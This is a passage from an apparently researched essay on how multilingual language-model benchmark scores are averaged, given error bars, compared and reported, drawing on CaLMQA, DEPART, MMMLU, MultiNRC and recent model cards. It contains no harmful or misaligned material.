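The strongest results may partly reflect how the benchmarks were made. Belebele takes its passages from FLORES, which is also one of the three translation sets. The HellaSwag versions are machine translations, so where machine translation is poor, the questions are probably worse too, and both scores fall together. Some of the correlations also rest on only three languages, and with so few, two unrelated measures have about a one in seven chance of a correlation above 0.9. The Belebele result is much less likely to be due to chance, with a correlation of 0.94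 across 115 languages for one of the trained measures.

Issaka and colleagues recommend screening models with translation first, then running proper tests where they matter most, and the evidence supports using translation this way. If a model can't translate simple sentences into Wolof, there is little point in paying people to grade its long answers. A good translation is less informative than a bad one, because the English sentence supplies all the facts. A model could translate a paragraph about King Ntare perfectly and still invent the reason for his name when asked.

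## What does an average across languages show and hide?

Once a model has a score in each language, evaluators usually combine the scores into one number. Let *sₗ* be the score in language *l*, *nₗ* the number of questions in that language, *pₗ* the number of people who speak it and *L* the number of languages. Three possible averages are:

- macro-average = Σ*sₗ* / *L*
- micro-average = Σ*nₗsₗ* / Σ*nₗ*
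- speaker-weighted average = Σ*pₗsₗ* / Σ*pₗ*

The macro-average is the expected score in a language drawn at random from the benchmark. The micro-average is the chance of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, and the speaker-weighted average is the expected score in the language of a randomly drawn speaker.

The 2024 version of CaLMQA has 1,471 culturally specific questions in 23 languages, so each language has 4.3% of the weight in a macro-average. Tongan has only 10 questions, so each one counts for 0.43% of the result, about ten times as much as each of the 102 Spanish questions. In a micro-average, every question counts for 0.07%, which raises the combined weight of the eleven high- and mid-resource languages from 48% to 63%.

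If a model scored 90% in each of those eleven languages and 30% in each of the twelve low-resource ones, its macro-average would be 58.7% and its micro-average 67.6%. The gap could be much larger in the 2025 version, for which Arora and colleagues crawled forums in the high-resource languages. If the low-resource languages still had 548 of the 51,700 questions, the model's micro-average would be 89.4%. A micro-average over crawled questions mostly measures how well a model does in languages with big forums.

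Weighting each language by its number of speakers seems fairer to people, but it needs figures that are hard to get. Speaker counts include bilingual people once for each language they speak, and not everyone who speaks a language would use a chatbot in it.

The weights can decide which model comes first. Uppadhyay and colleagues give the average scores of seven models in each of the 2020 resource classes. These are two of them:

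| Model | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.9% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.1% | 41.3% | 49.8% | 66.9% | 73.5% |

When the five classes count equally, GPT-OSS and Qwen have almost the same average, at 54.1% and 53.5%. But Joshi and colleagues put 222 languages in class 1 and only seven in class 5. If every language had its class's average score and all languages counted equally, GPT-OSS would lead by 47.8% to 40.5%. Weighted by speakers, Qwen would lead by 60.6% to 57.9%, because the seven class 5 languages have 2.5 billion speakers. These figures exclude the billion people whose languages are in class 0, and they are rough because the benchmarks cover only 63 languages.

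### The margin of error

A different set of questions of the same kind would give somewhat different scores. To estimate how different, we can treat the questions in each language as a random sample of those that somebody could have asked. The variance of the score in language *l* is then about *sₗ*(1 − *sₗ*)/*nₗ*. If the questions in different languages are independent, the variances add up, and dividing the sum of the scores by *L* divides its variance by *L*². The standard error of the macro-average is therefore

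SE = (1/*L*) × √(Σ *sₗ*(1 − *sₗ*)/*nₗ*).

If a model scores 50% in all 23 languages of the 2024 version of CaLMQA, the standard error of its average across languages is 1.62 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.2 points. Tongan and Papiamento, with 20 questions between them, contribute 36% of the variance. Adding 80 questions split between these two languages would reduce the standard error to 1.37 points, while adding 80 in Spanish would leave it at 1.62.

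The formula doesn't work for a parallel benchmark, because a mathematics problem that is hard in French is probably hard in Thai too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating all versions of a question as one cluster. MGSM, for example, has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, or 2,500 questions. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.62 points when clustering them by problem.

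Clustering is simple when every question is available in every language. The evaluator averages each problem's scores over the languages, then calculates the standard error from the 250 averages. If the scores on two versions of the same problem have an average correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (*L* − 1)ρ.

The MGSM figures imply a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 answers contain about as much information as 700 answers to unrelated questions. Translating the problems into an unlimited number of languages would only reduce the standard error from 1.62 to about 1.44 points, because there would still be only 250 problems.

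CaLMQA needs this correction only for its 51 translated control questions, because people wrote its culturally specific questions separately in each language. The control questions have 1,173 versions across 23 languages. For a model that gets half of these versions right, the naive standard error is 1.5 points, and the clustered one would be 3.9 if ρ were the same as in MGSM.

Some newer work follows this advice. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) tests each item in 27 combinations of languages. It estimates the error by repeatedly drawing items at random, each with all 27 versions, and measuring how much the results vary. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered errors from an evaluation's individual results. Its developers point out that all of its methods are decades old.

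When two models answer the same questions, it is better to calculate the standard error of the gap between them from their difference on each question than from their two averages. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out. If each model has a standard error of 1.62 points and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 if the correlation is ignored.

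These calculations take the languages as given, so they measure how precisely we know the average for these 23 languages. When researchers want to draw conclusions about languages in general, as they often do, the choice of languages is a second source of error. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured both sources of error on the reading test XQuAD with four fairly small models. Repeating the test in one language, with resampled questions and new answers, typically changed a model's score by about 1 point (0.7 to 1.5, depending on the model). The scores in different languages had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points.

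For Aya Expanse 8B the two figures were 1.5 and 12 points. With a dozen languages, its average would have a standard error of about 0.4 points as an estimate for those languages and 3.5 points as an estimate for languages in general. Even 3.5 points is probably too small for the world's roughly 7,000 languages, because the calculation treats the dozen as a random sample, while benchmark creators choose languages for which they can find text and people.

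### Languages that are missing

Claude 3 Opus averaged 95.23% on the surface check in the 2024 preprint. That average covers only 19 languages, because Arora and colleagues left out the four their software couldn't identify (Balochi, Hiligaynon, Kirundi and Papiamento). All four are low-resource, so the average includes every high- and mid-resource language but only eight of the twelve low-resource ones.

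The 19 known scores add up to 19 × 95.23, or 1,809.4. If Claude had failed every time in the other four languages, the average over all 23 would be 1,809.4/23, or 78.7%. If it had always passed in those four, the average would be (1,809.4 + 400)/23, or 96.1%. No statistical test can narrow this 17-point range, because it comes from the four unknown scores rather than from sampling error.

In the preprint's human evaluation, native speakers judged only two of 40 Kirundi answers from Claude and GPT-4 Turbo to be fully in Kirundi. Claude wrote 20 of the 40, so at most two of its answers (10%) were fully in Kirundi. If that rate holds for the rest of the Kirundi questions, its average over all 23 languages can't be above 92.1%, even with perfect scores in the other three missing languages. So 95.23% is very likely too high an estimate for all of CaLMQA.

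Missing languages also affect comparisons between models. Claude led GPT-4 Turbo by an average of 2.17 points over 19 languages. That lead would disappear over all 23 if GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude by an average of about 10 points in the missing four.

How to score a missing language depends on why it is missing. When Gemini 1.5 Pro's API returned an error for a question in Faroese or Tongan, zero was the right score because the user got no answer. If the evaluator's software can't recognise Balochi, the model's score is unknown, and neither zero nor the average of the other languages is a good estimate. In that case, reporting the lowest and highest possible averages is more honest than choosing a single figure.

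### Equal averages and unequal languages

Even when no data are missing, two models with the same average can be very different to use. Model A scores 90% in three languages and 10% in a fourth, and model B scores 70% in all four.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-average | 70% | 70% |
| Minimum | 10% | 70% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.21 | 0 |
| Sen welfare | 55% | 70% |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is

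*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*| / (2*L*² × mean).

It is 0 when all the scores are equal and approaches 1 when one language out of many has all the correct answers. Model A has three pairs of languages that differ by 80 points. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the sum is 480, and *G* is 480/(2 × 16 × 70), or 0.21. Sen welfare, named after the economist Amartya Sen, reduces the mean according to how unequal the scores are:

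*W* = mean × (1 − *G*).

For model A, this is 70 × (1 − 0.214), or 55.

Uppadhyay and colleagues make three criticisms of measures like the Gini coefficient. The first is that a low value can conceal a wide gap between languages. Qwen3.5-122B had the lowest Gini coefficient of their seven models on knowledge and understanding tests, at 0.064, where 0 means equal scores in every language. Yet the difference between its best and worst languages averaged 36% of its mean score, or roughly 27 points.

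The second criticism is that most of these measures don't account for how high the scores are. A model that scores 5% in every language has a perfect Gini coefficient of 0. In a less extreme example from the paper's results, Sarvam-30B and Aya Expanse 32B had almost the same Gini coefficient on the same tests (0.110 and 0.112), though their mean scores were 35.4% and 56.2%. Sen welfare largely avoids this problem, giving 32.5% for Sarvam and 50.2% for Aya.

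Finally, none of the measures shows why the scores are unequal, but neither does the mean, and nobody expects a single summary figure to do so.

In multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses also hide some of the inequality. If a model scores 85%, 85%, 85% and 40% in four languages on questions with four options, the Gini coefficient of its scores is 0.11. Without random guessing, the scores would be 80%, 80%, 80% and 20%, and the coefficient would be 0.17.

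### The average or the worst-off language

Model B performs more evenly across languages than model A but is worse in three of the four, so deciding which is better requires a value judgment. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, observed that researchers usually decide by taking a plain average, without giving a reason.

If a model is at least as good as its rival in every language and better in some, it is the better choice on almost any view. For other cases, Choudhury and Deshpande describe two main options. The utilitarian option is to choose the model with the highest average, so that a one-point gain counts the same in any language. The other, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls, is the max-min rule, which selects the model whose lowest score is highest.

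They favour the Rawlsian option. Multilingual models are popular largely because they serve languages with too little data for a model of their own, so it is odd to select them by a measure that can hide failure in those languages. They also give a mathematical argument that doesn't depend on caring most about the worst-off. Any weighted average of a model's scores is at least as high as its lowest score, and equals it if the lowest-scoring language has all the weight. The model with the highest minimum score therefore has the best guaranteed result for someone who doesn't know which weights are right, or expects them to change.

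That guarantee is very cautious, however. Model A's weighted average is 90 − 80*w*, where *w* is the weight of its weak language, so it beats model B whenever that language has less than a quarter of the weight. A company that knows that 5% of its users speak the weak language has no reason to plan for a future in which all of them do. (It might still choose model B because it thinks that those 5% deserve a usable product, but that is a moral reason.)

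The plain average also uses all the scores, whereas the minimum depends on only one, often the one for the language with the least data. If a model can answer 70% of questions in every language and is tested on 10 questions each in Tongan and Papiamento, there is a 28% chance that it will score 50% or less in at least one of them. Adding a language to a benchmark can never raise the minimum, so a developer who tests more languages will tend to look worse.

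Choudhury and Deshpande compared the two options on published results from 2020. The figures below are for XLM-R and MMTE, two early multilingual models.

| Task | XLM-R average | XLM-R minimum | MMTE average | MMTE minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Answering questions (TyDi QA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Finding names | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

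XLM-R has the higher average on all three tasks, and MMTE has the higher minimum, meaning its lowest score in any language. For parts of speech, MMTE seems clearly better, since its minimum is 27 points higher and its average only 0.3 points lower. For finding names, the max-min rule, which picks the model with the higher minimum, lowers the average by 7 points and raises the minimum from 1.3 to 3.9, which is still useless. The choice is harder on TyDi QA, where MMTE's average is 7 points lower but its minimum is 18 points higher. Neither the max-min rule nor choosing by average gives sensible answers on all three tasks, which is a good reason to look at both figures.

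Before applying either rule, Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking languages with unusually high or low scores, in case the test is at fault. They also suggest breaking ties between the lowest scores by comparing the second-lowest, then the third-lowest, and so on.

Weighted averages are a third option, and they could account for speakers, the usefulness of each task and the quality of each test. Choudhury and Deshpande had not come across any study that used them, presumably because the weights are hard to justify. The right weights depend partly on whether fairness is owed to languages or to people. If each language counts in its own right, equal weights make sense, and Tongan matters as much as Spanish. If a language stands for the people who use it, the number of users and their needs both matter. Test accuracy is then a poor measure, because speakers of one language might get more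 from a predictive keyboard than from a model that does well on logic questions.

### Rankings that depend on the languages

Published averages often combine languages in which different models are ahead. Kreutzer and colleagues re-examined a comparison between Aya Expanse 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on 500 difficult prompts in 23 languages, with GPT-4o choosing the better reply. Aya's lead (its share of wins minus its share of losses) averaged 0.49. Without ties, Aya would have won about three comparisons in four. But its lead was 0.93 in Hebrew and −0.21 in English, so an English speaker who agreed with GPT-4o's choices would have preferred Qwen's replies more often than Aya's.

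The choice of languages probably increased Aya's average, because Cohere built Aya Expanse for the same 23 languages. The non-English prompts were also machine translations, which seemed to favour Aya's smaller model in Kreutzer and colleagues' round-trip experiment. Qwen won in English, the only language with the original prompts, but this doesn't prove that translation explains the difference, since Qwen could simply be better at English.

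They also checked how many prompts it took to tell the models apart. A few were enough in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese. Without ties, the standard error of a lead *d* over *n* prompts is √((1 − *d*²)/*n*), so with 300 prompts a lead has to be at least about 0.11 to be statistically significant. The two models may therefore be equally good in Chinese, or one may have a small advantage that would take many more prompts to detect.

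Testing every language separately raises the chance of a false positive. If two models were equally good in all 23 languages, there would still be a 69% chance that independent tests at the usual 5% level would show at least one significant difference. Kreutzer and colleagues mention the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 23 languages, each difference would need a p-value below 0.0022 to count as significant.

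A second analysis used a public leaderboard of models in European languages. Kreutzer and colleagues took the top five models and ranked them separately for languages with over 50 million, 10 to 50 million and under 10 million native speakers. The ranks below average over GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and the exam questions of MMLU:

| Model | All languages | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
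| Qwen2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 7B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Someone choosing a model for Estonian or Slovenian from the overall ranking would put Mixtral second, when it was fourth for small languages. The choice of task matters as well. Qwen is first in every column of this table, but on MMLU alone it was second overall and fourth in the small languages. (The paper gives ranks without the scores behind them, so some of these changes may reflect tiny differences.)

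All of these are official languages of the European Union, and many have plenty of digital text. Finnish, with about 5 million speakers, counts as small here. Rankings could change more in a benchmark that also included Wolof or Fijian.

### Adjusting for easy and hard tests

When languages appear in different tests, a plain average can also rank the languages in the wrong order. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) analysed 1,364 published scores from 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. By plain average, Haitian Creole was among the ten best-served languages, but it appeared in only one dataset, XCOPA, a two-option test of cause and effect on which GPT-4 scored 99.6% in English.

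To adjust for this, Hu and colleagues assume that each score is a sum of separate effects:

score = μ + language effect + task effect + model effect + noise.

They estimate these from all the scores together. They then add the language effect and the task effect to μ to get what they call the performance potential, the score to expect from an average model in that language on that task. A language's overall potential uses the mean task effect, so a language no longer benefits from appearing only in an easy test. After this adjustment, Haitian Creole fell to 34th.

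They divide a model's actual score by the potential to get its performance realisation ratio. If an average model would score 50% in Swahili on some test, a model that scores 60% has a ratio of 1.2. The mean ratio measures how good a model is overall. They measure how uneven it is with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the ratios divided by their mean.

By these measures, a better model can be less even across languages. GPT-4 had a higher mean ratio than mBERT and mT5-Base, two much smaller models that researchers had trained further for each task, but its ratios varied more. OpenAI's newer models were both better and more even than its older ones.

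"Potential" here means only the average score of the models in the sample. If every model is bad at Kirundi, the potential is low, and a ratio of 1 means that a model is as bad as the rest. A model could have the same ratio in both languages while scoring 80% in Spanish and 15% in Kirundi. Hu and colleagues defend this as a form of equal opportunity, since equal scores are unrealistic when languages have such different amounts of data. The ratio is useful for comparing models, but a Kirundi speaker who wants to know whether a model is usable needs the score itself.

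The adjustment also assumes that a hard test lowers scores by the same amount in every language. Haitian Creole's new rank still comes from a single dataset, so its true rank could be well above or below 34th. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis on two other collections of tests and got similar rankings, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.79 for the languages they shared.

### Where the differences come from

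*DEPART*, published in May 2026, extends this approach to newer models and tries to predict the language effects. Uppadhyay and colleagues first checked whether the same languages are difficult for different models. On most tests they largely were, with a median agreement of about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings).

The average score also rose with resource class within each of two groups of tests. On knowledge and understanding, it rose from 43.2% in class 1 to 68.0% in class 5. On reasoning, which here includes mathematics, common sense and reading, it rose from 38.2% to 71.4%. The paper describes the score as nearly doubling in both groups, but it did so only on the reasoning tests.

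Allowing for the model and the test, scores in different languages had a standard deviation of 7.8 points on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning. The researchers then added several features of each language to the equation: its resource class, its script, its language family, and how far its grammar, sounds and location are from those of English. The share of the variance that these features explain is

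*R*² = 1 − (standard deviation with the features / standard deviation without them)².

This came to 79% on understanding and 92% on reasoning. The 90% intervals are wide, at 57 to 93% and 73 to 99%. Because the formula squares the standard deviations, the percentages make the reduction look larger than it is in points. On understanding, the unexplained standard deviation is still 3.5 points, or 45% of the original 7.8.

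Overfitting is also a risk. With only about 60 languages, some scripts and families must contain just one or two, and an equation can fit such a language almost perfectly without capturing a general pattern. A different method's predictions for unseen languages were off by about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. These are useful rough forecasts, but the ones for reasoning are considerably less precise than you would expect from the 92% figure.

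The results also don't show that a language's script or grammar causes low scores. Languages that use the Ethiopic script, for example, also tend to have little text online, and the study can't fully separate the effects of script and amount of text. The distinction matters because the amount of text is easier to change than the script.

In the same analysis, differences between models made up 67% of the variance on understanding tests, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. On reasoning tests, this share was only 13%, while 46% came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single average for multilingual reasoning is misleading and that evaluators should report each test separately. The exact shares are uncertain because the analysis covered only seven models, but the difference is large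 enough to take seriously.

Individual models also had strengths and weaknesses in particular languages that none of the measured features explained, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points on understanding and 5.3 on reasoning. Suppose one model averages 3 points higher than another on understanding tests. The gap between them then varies across languages around that 3-point average, with a standard deviation of about 6.2 (4.4 × √2). If these deviations are normally distributed, the model with the lower average is better in roughly three languages out of ten.

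### What to put beside the mean

A reader who wants to use a model in one language needs the score in that language, so the most useful addition to a mean is the full list of scores, with the number of questions used for each. Readers can then calculate any other average, with their own weights. Hu and colleagues could not use a more detailed equation because many benchmarks publish only averages across languages.

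When there is no room for the full list next to the mean, a few other figures prevent the worst misunderstandings. This is what they would look like for Claude 3 Opus's surface score in the 2024 preprint:

| Beside the mean of 95.23% | Claude 3 Opus, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Languages included | 19 of 23 |
| Languages missing, and why | Balochi, Hiligaynon, Kirundi and Papiamento; the software could not identify them |
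| Possible mean over all 23 | 78.7% to 96.1% |
| Lowest score | Probably Afar, where most models answered in the right language 24 to 32% of the time |
| Culturally specific questions per language | 10 (Tongan) to 102 (Spanish) |
| Lead over the next model | 2.17 points over GPT-4 Turbo, in the same 19 languages |

The evaluator should also report a standard error for the lead, calculated from the paired differences and clustered if the questions are translations of each other. For a test of correctness, the table should include the surface pass rate. Separate means for high- and low-resource languages are worth adding if the evaluator states the cut-off between the two groups.

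## How do developers report multilingual results, and where do current models stand?

When developers release a model, they usually publish benchmark scores in a technical report or a shorter "model card". They choose which benchmarks and languages to include and how to average the scores. Kreutzer and colleagues recorded which public generative tests developers reported for 14 releases of open models that the developers describe as multilingual. In a generative test, the model writes text instead of choosing an option. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the survey is useful as evidence of reporting habits but not of what models can do now.

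Only three tests appear in five or more of the releases. FLORES-200, a translation test in 200 languages, appears in 11; MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, in eight; and XL-Sum, which asks for summaries of BBC news articles, in five. The table shows how many languages each developer tested. A dash means the release did not include the test.

| Model | Languages supported | FLORES-200 | MGSM | XL-Sum |
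|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA-500 | 546 | 199 | 10 | 44 |
| Aya-101 | 101 | 99 | – | 45 |
| FuxiTranyu | 43 | – | – | 15 |
| PangeaLLM | 39 | 11 | 10? | – |
| EuroLLM | 35 | 34 | – | – |
| Salamandra | 35 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen2 | About 30 | Not stated | 10? | – |
| Babel | 25 | 25 | 10? | – |
| Aya Expanse | 23 | 22 | 7 | – |
| Sailor2 | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| SEA-LION | 13 | 4 | – | 4 |
| SeaLLM | 12 | 12 | 6 | – |
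| Llama 3 | 8 | – | 7 | – |

(The fourteenth model, PolyLM, reported none of the three.)

Coverage of supported languages is best in translation. Babel, Sailor2 and SeaLLM report FLORES-200 scores for every language they support, and three other models lack scores for only one or two. For Aya Expanse and EuroLLM, the missing language is probably English, since developers usually test translation into or out of English. Four of the others cover 9% to 36% of their languages.

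Coverage is much worse in mathematics, mainly because MGSM has so few languages. EMMA-500's developers could test only 10 of its 546 languages on it, or less than 2%. A developer who wanted to report a result in Kirundi could use FLORES-200 or XL-Sum, which both include it, but not MGSM. (The figure of seven for Llama 3 looks like a slip, because MGSM has no Hindi, Italian or Portuguese version, and those are three of Llama's eight languages.)

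Kreutzer and colleagues' survey covers 37 combinations of a model and a test, and they used question marks for the four where the tested languages were unclear. That is a smaller share than I would have guessed from their complaint that developers sometimes don't name the languages. But they left out models whose developers reported no generative tests, such as Mixtral, so reporting across the whole field was probably worse.

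Seven other tests each appear in only one release, and nearly all of them cover open-ended writing or conversation, the abilities closest to what CaLMQA measures. For six of the seven, the same group made both the test and the model. Until other developers use such a test, readers have little to compare its scores with, even if the test itself is good.

### One benchmark, several versions

Developers' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Kreutzer and colleagues found that developers used three different measures of translation quality for FLORES-200. For MGSM, developers varied the number of worked examples in the prompt.

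The most popular benchmark for multilingual models is translated MMLU, a multiple-choice test that exists in several versions. OpenAI released professional translations under the name MMMLU, Meta used Google Translate for its Llama 3 report, and Singh and colleagues combined several kinds of translation in Global-MMLU. Developers can also score the test in different ways, for example by taking the option with the highest probability or by looking for the answer in the model's reply. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, developers rarely specify which method they used, although the choice can change how the models rank.

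The wording of the instruction matters too. Kreutzer and colleagues tested three models on the German part of INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge, with three versions of the instruction:

| Instruction | Aya Expanse 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 46.0% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| Version 2 | 48.9% | 48.2% | 49.6% |
| Version 3 | 42.4% | 51.1% | 51.1% |

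Llama is first with one version, last with another and tied for first with the third. The percentages all fit a test of 139 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 4 points, so no model is clearly better. But Llama's developer could have reported a lead over both rivals by publishing only the first version's results, and Gemma's developer could have done the same with the second. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts, the evaluation code and the models' answers, which would let others check for this kind of selective reporting.

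### Translated tests near their ceiling

More recent model cards often include MMMLU, which covers 14 languages besides English, including Swahili and Yoruba but none of CaLMQA's twelve low-resource languages. Some cards also include Global PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense in about 100 languages. People wrote its questions in each language rather than translating them, but each question has only two options.

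For proprietary models, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) compares two Gemini models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. For open-weight models, Google DeepMind published a card for Gemma 4. In the Hacker News discussion *Google releases Gemma 4 open models*, a user collected Qwen3.5's scores from Alibaba's model cards.

| Test | Score from guessing | Models | Date | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
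| MMMLU | 25% | Four proprietary models | November 2025 | 89.1–91.8% |
| MMMLU | 25% | Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 88.4% |
| MMMLU | 25% | Qwen3.5, open-weight versions | April 2026 | 85.2–86.7% |
| Global PIQA | 50% | Four proprietary models | November 2025 | 90.1–93.4% |

The 2025 models are no longer current, but they already scored close to the practical maximum on MMMLU a year ago. That maximum is somewhat below 100% because some of MMLU's questions and official answers are wrong, and translation adds more mistakes.

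The small differences that remain can still be statistically significant. MMMLU has about 14,000 questions in each language, so even if we treat all the translations of a question as a single observation, the standard error of a score near 88% is only about 0.3 points. Gemma's lead of 1.7 points over the best of these Qwen models is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of questions. Users may still not notice it, as Kreutzer and colleagues warn that with enough questions, even differences too small for people to notice can be significant.

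Whether the average includes English hardly matters here. If Gemma scored 93% in English, adding English to the other 14 languages would raise its average from 88.4% to 88.7%. The choice of languages can matter more in other tests. One model's speech averages on the Gemma 4 card exclude Chinese, according to a footnote. Its error rate on FLEURS, a speech recognition test, is 0.069, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for two other models, and the missing language could explain part of the difference.

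### What a score of 90% leaves open

A high average limits how far the other languages can be behind English on average, but a single language can be much further behind. Gemma averages 88.4% across the other 14 languages, and no model can score above 100% in English, so the average gap is at most about 12 points. But if Gemma scored 92% in 13 of those languages, it could score 42% in the last one and still average 88.4%.

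Global PIQA's average could hide even more, because it covers more languages and guessing gives 50%. With 100 languages, a model could do no better than guessing in 13, make no mistakes in the other 87, and still average about 93.4%. That case is extreme, but readers can't rule out milder versions without each language's score.

Most languages are also missing from MMMLU. NVIDIA, which offers Gemma 4 31B on its platform, describes the model as supporting over 140 languages, about ten times as many as MMMLU covers. "Support" has no agreed definition and may mean little more than that the training data included some text in the language.

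MMMLU and Global PIQA are also multiple-choice tests, so a model that understood every question but always replied in English could get full marks. Measuring the surface pass rate would require a separate test.

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o was more informative. OpenAI worked with outside researchers and language facilitators to test the model in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba, and reported that GPT-4o narrowed the gap between these languages and English. The results are obsolete, but naming the languages and comparing each with English gives a Hausa speaker information that an MMMLU average can't, particularly since MMMLU has no Hausa version.

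The broadest evidence of a gap in newer models is probably still the 27.5-point difference that Uppadhyay and colleagues measured between the best- and worst-resourced classes of languages they tested. This is much larger than MMMLU's 12-point limit for Gemma, mainly because their benchmarks include many more languages with little text. The leading proprietary models may well have a smaller gap, but high averages over 14 mostly well-resourced languages are weak evidence for that.

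### Leaderboards for particular languages

Public leaderboards also report scores in particular languages. Kreutzer and colleagues listed 15 non-English leaderboards in early 2025. Eleven covered a single language, such as Polish, Hebrew or Korean. The broadest covered 21 European languages, and another covered 18 African languages.

Among models with up to about 14 billion parameters, a model built for the language or region beat the open multilingual models on nine of the 15 leaderboards. The exceptions were the European, African, Indian, Persian, Czech and French ones. These rankings are too old to guide a choice of model now, but they give someone who needs only Polish a good reason to check a Polish leaderboard before relying on a multilingual average.

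### MultiNRC

Scale, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, built the Multilingual Native Reasoning Challenge (MultiNRC) as a harder alternative to translated tests. Native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese wrote more than 1,000 reasoning questions, including wordplay, questions about local culture and mathematics problems with a cultural element. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human reviewers more than 95% of the time.

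Scale tested 14 leading models of 2025. The best, a version of OpenAI's o3-pro, scored 49%. The culturally relevant mathematics problems were the hardest category, with an average score of 23.3%, and Spanish was the hardest language.

The low scores partly reflect how Scale chose the questions. It kept a question only if at least three of five leading models got it wrong. At most two of the five could be right on any question it kept, so their average in that round could not exceed 40%, however well they reasoned in French. o3-pro's score of 49% therefore doesn't mean that it would fail half of the reasoning questions a French speaker might ask. The selection also puts those five models at a disadvantage against models that weren't used in it.

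The overall ranking hides differences between categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro was third overall but first on the mathematics problems, while an o3-pro model did especially well on wordplay, particularly in French. A French speaker who wanted help with puns might reasonably have chosen a different model from one who wanted help with local tax calculations.

Scale also had native speakers translate two of the categories into English and retested the models. Scores rose substantially on the mathematics problems but hardly changed on the cultural reasoning questions. Scale had selected questions that models failed in the original language, so we should expect some improvement in any other version, and the translators may also have made some local terms clearer. The lack of improvement on the cultural questions is therefore the more convincing result. Like the similar experiment with MSQA, it suggests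 that the models lacked the cultural knowledge.

### The newest models

All of these scores predate the newest models. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, dates the Gemini 4 Argon card to 13 October 2026. It lists eight other Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite models between that one and Gemini 3 Pro, which was the latest Gemini model less than a year earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. Even MSQA, from July 2026, is too early to include either model.

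The companies introduce their new models mainly with abilities other than multilingual performance. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Anthropic features cybersecurity prominently in the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also published its announcement in Filipino, which MMMLU does not cover, so even a perfect MMMLU score would not show how well the model handles Filipino.

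The newest models are probably at least as good as their predecessors on MMMLU, but earlier models already scored around 90%, so the average had little room to rise. Harder native tests such as MSQA leave more room, but a newer model doesn't always score higher on them. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's scores dropped in Chinese and Thai.
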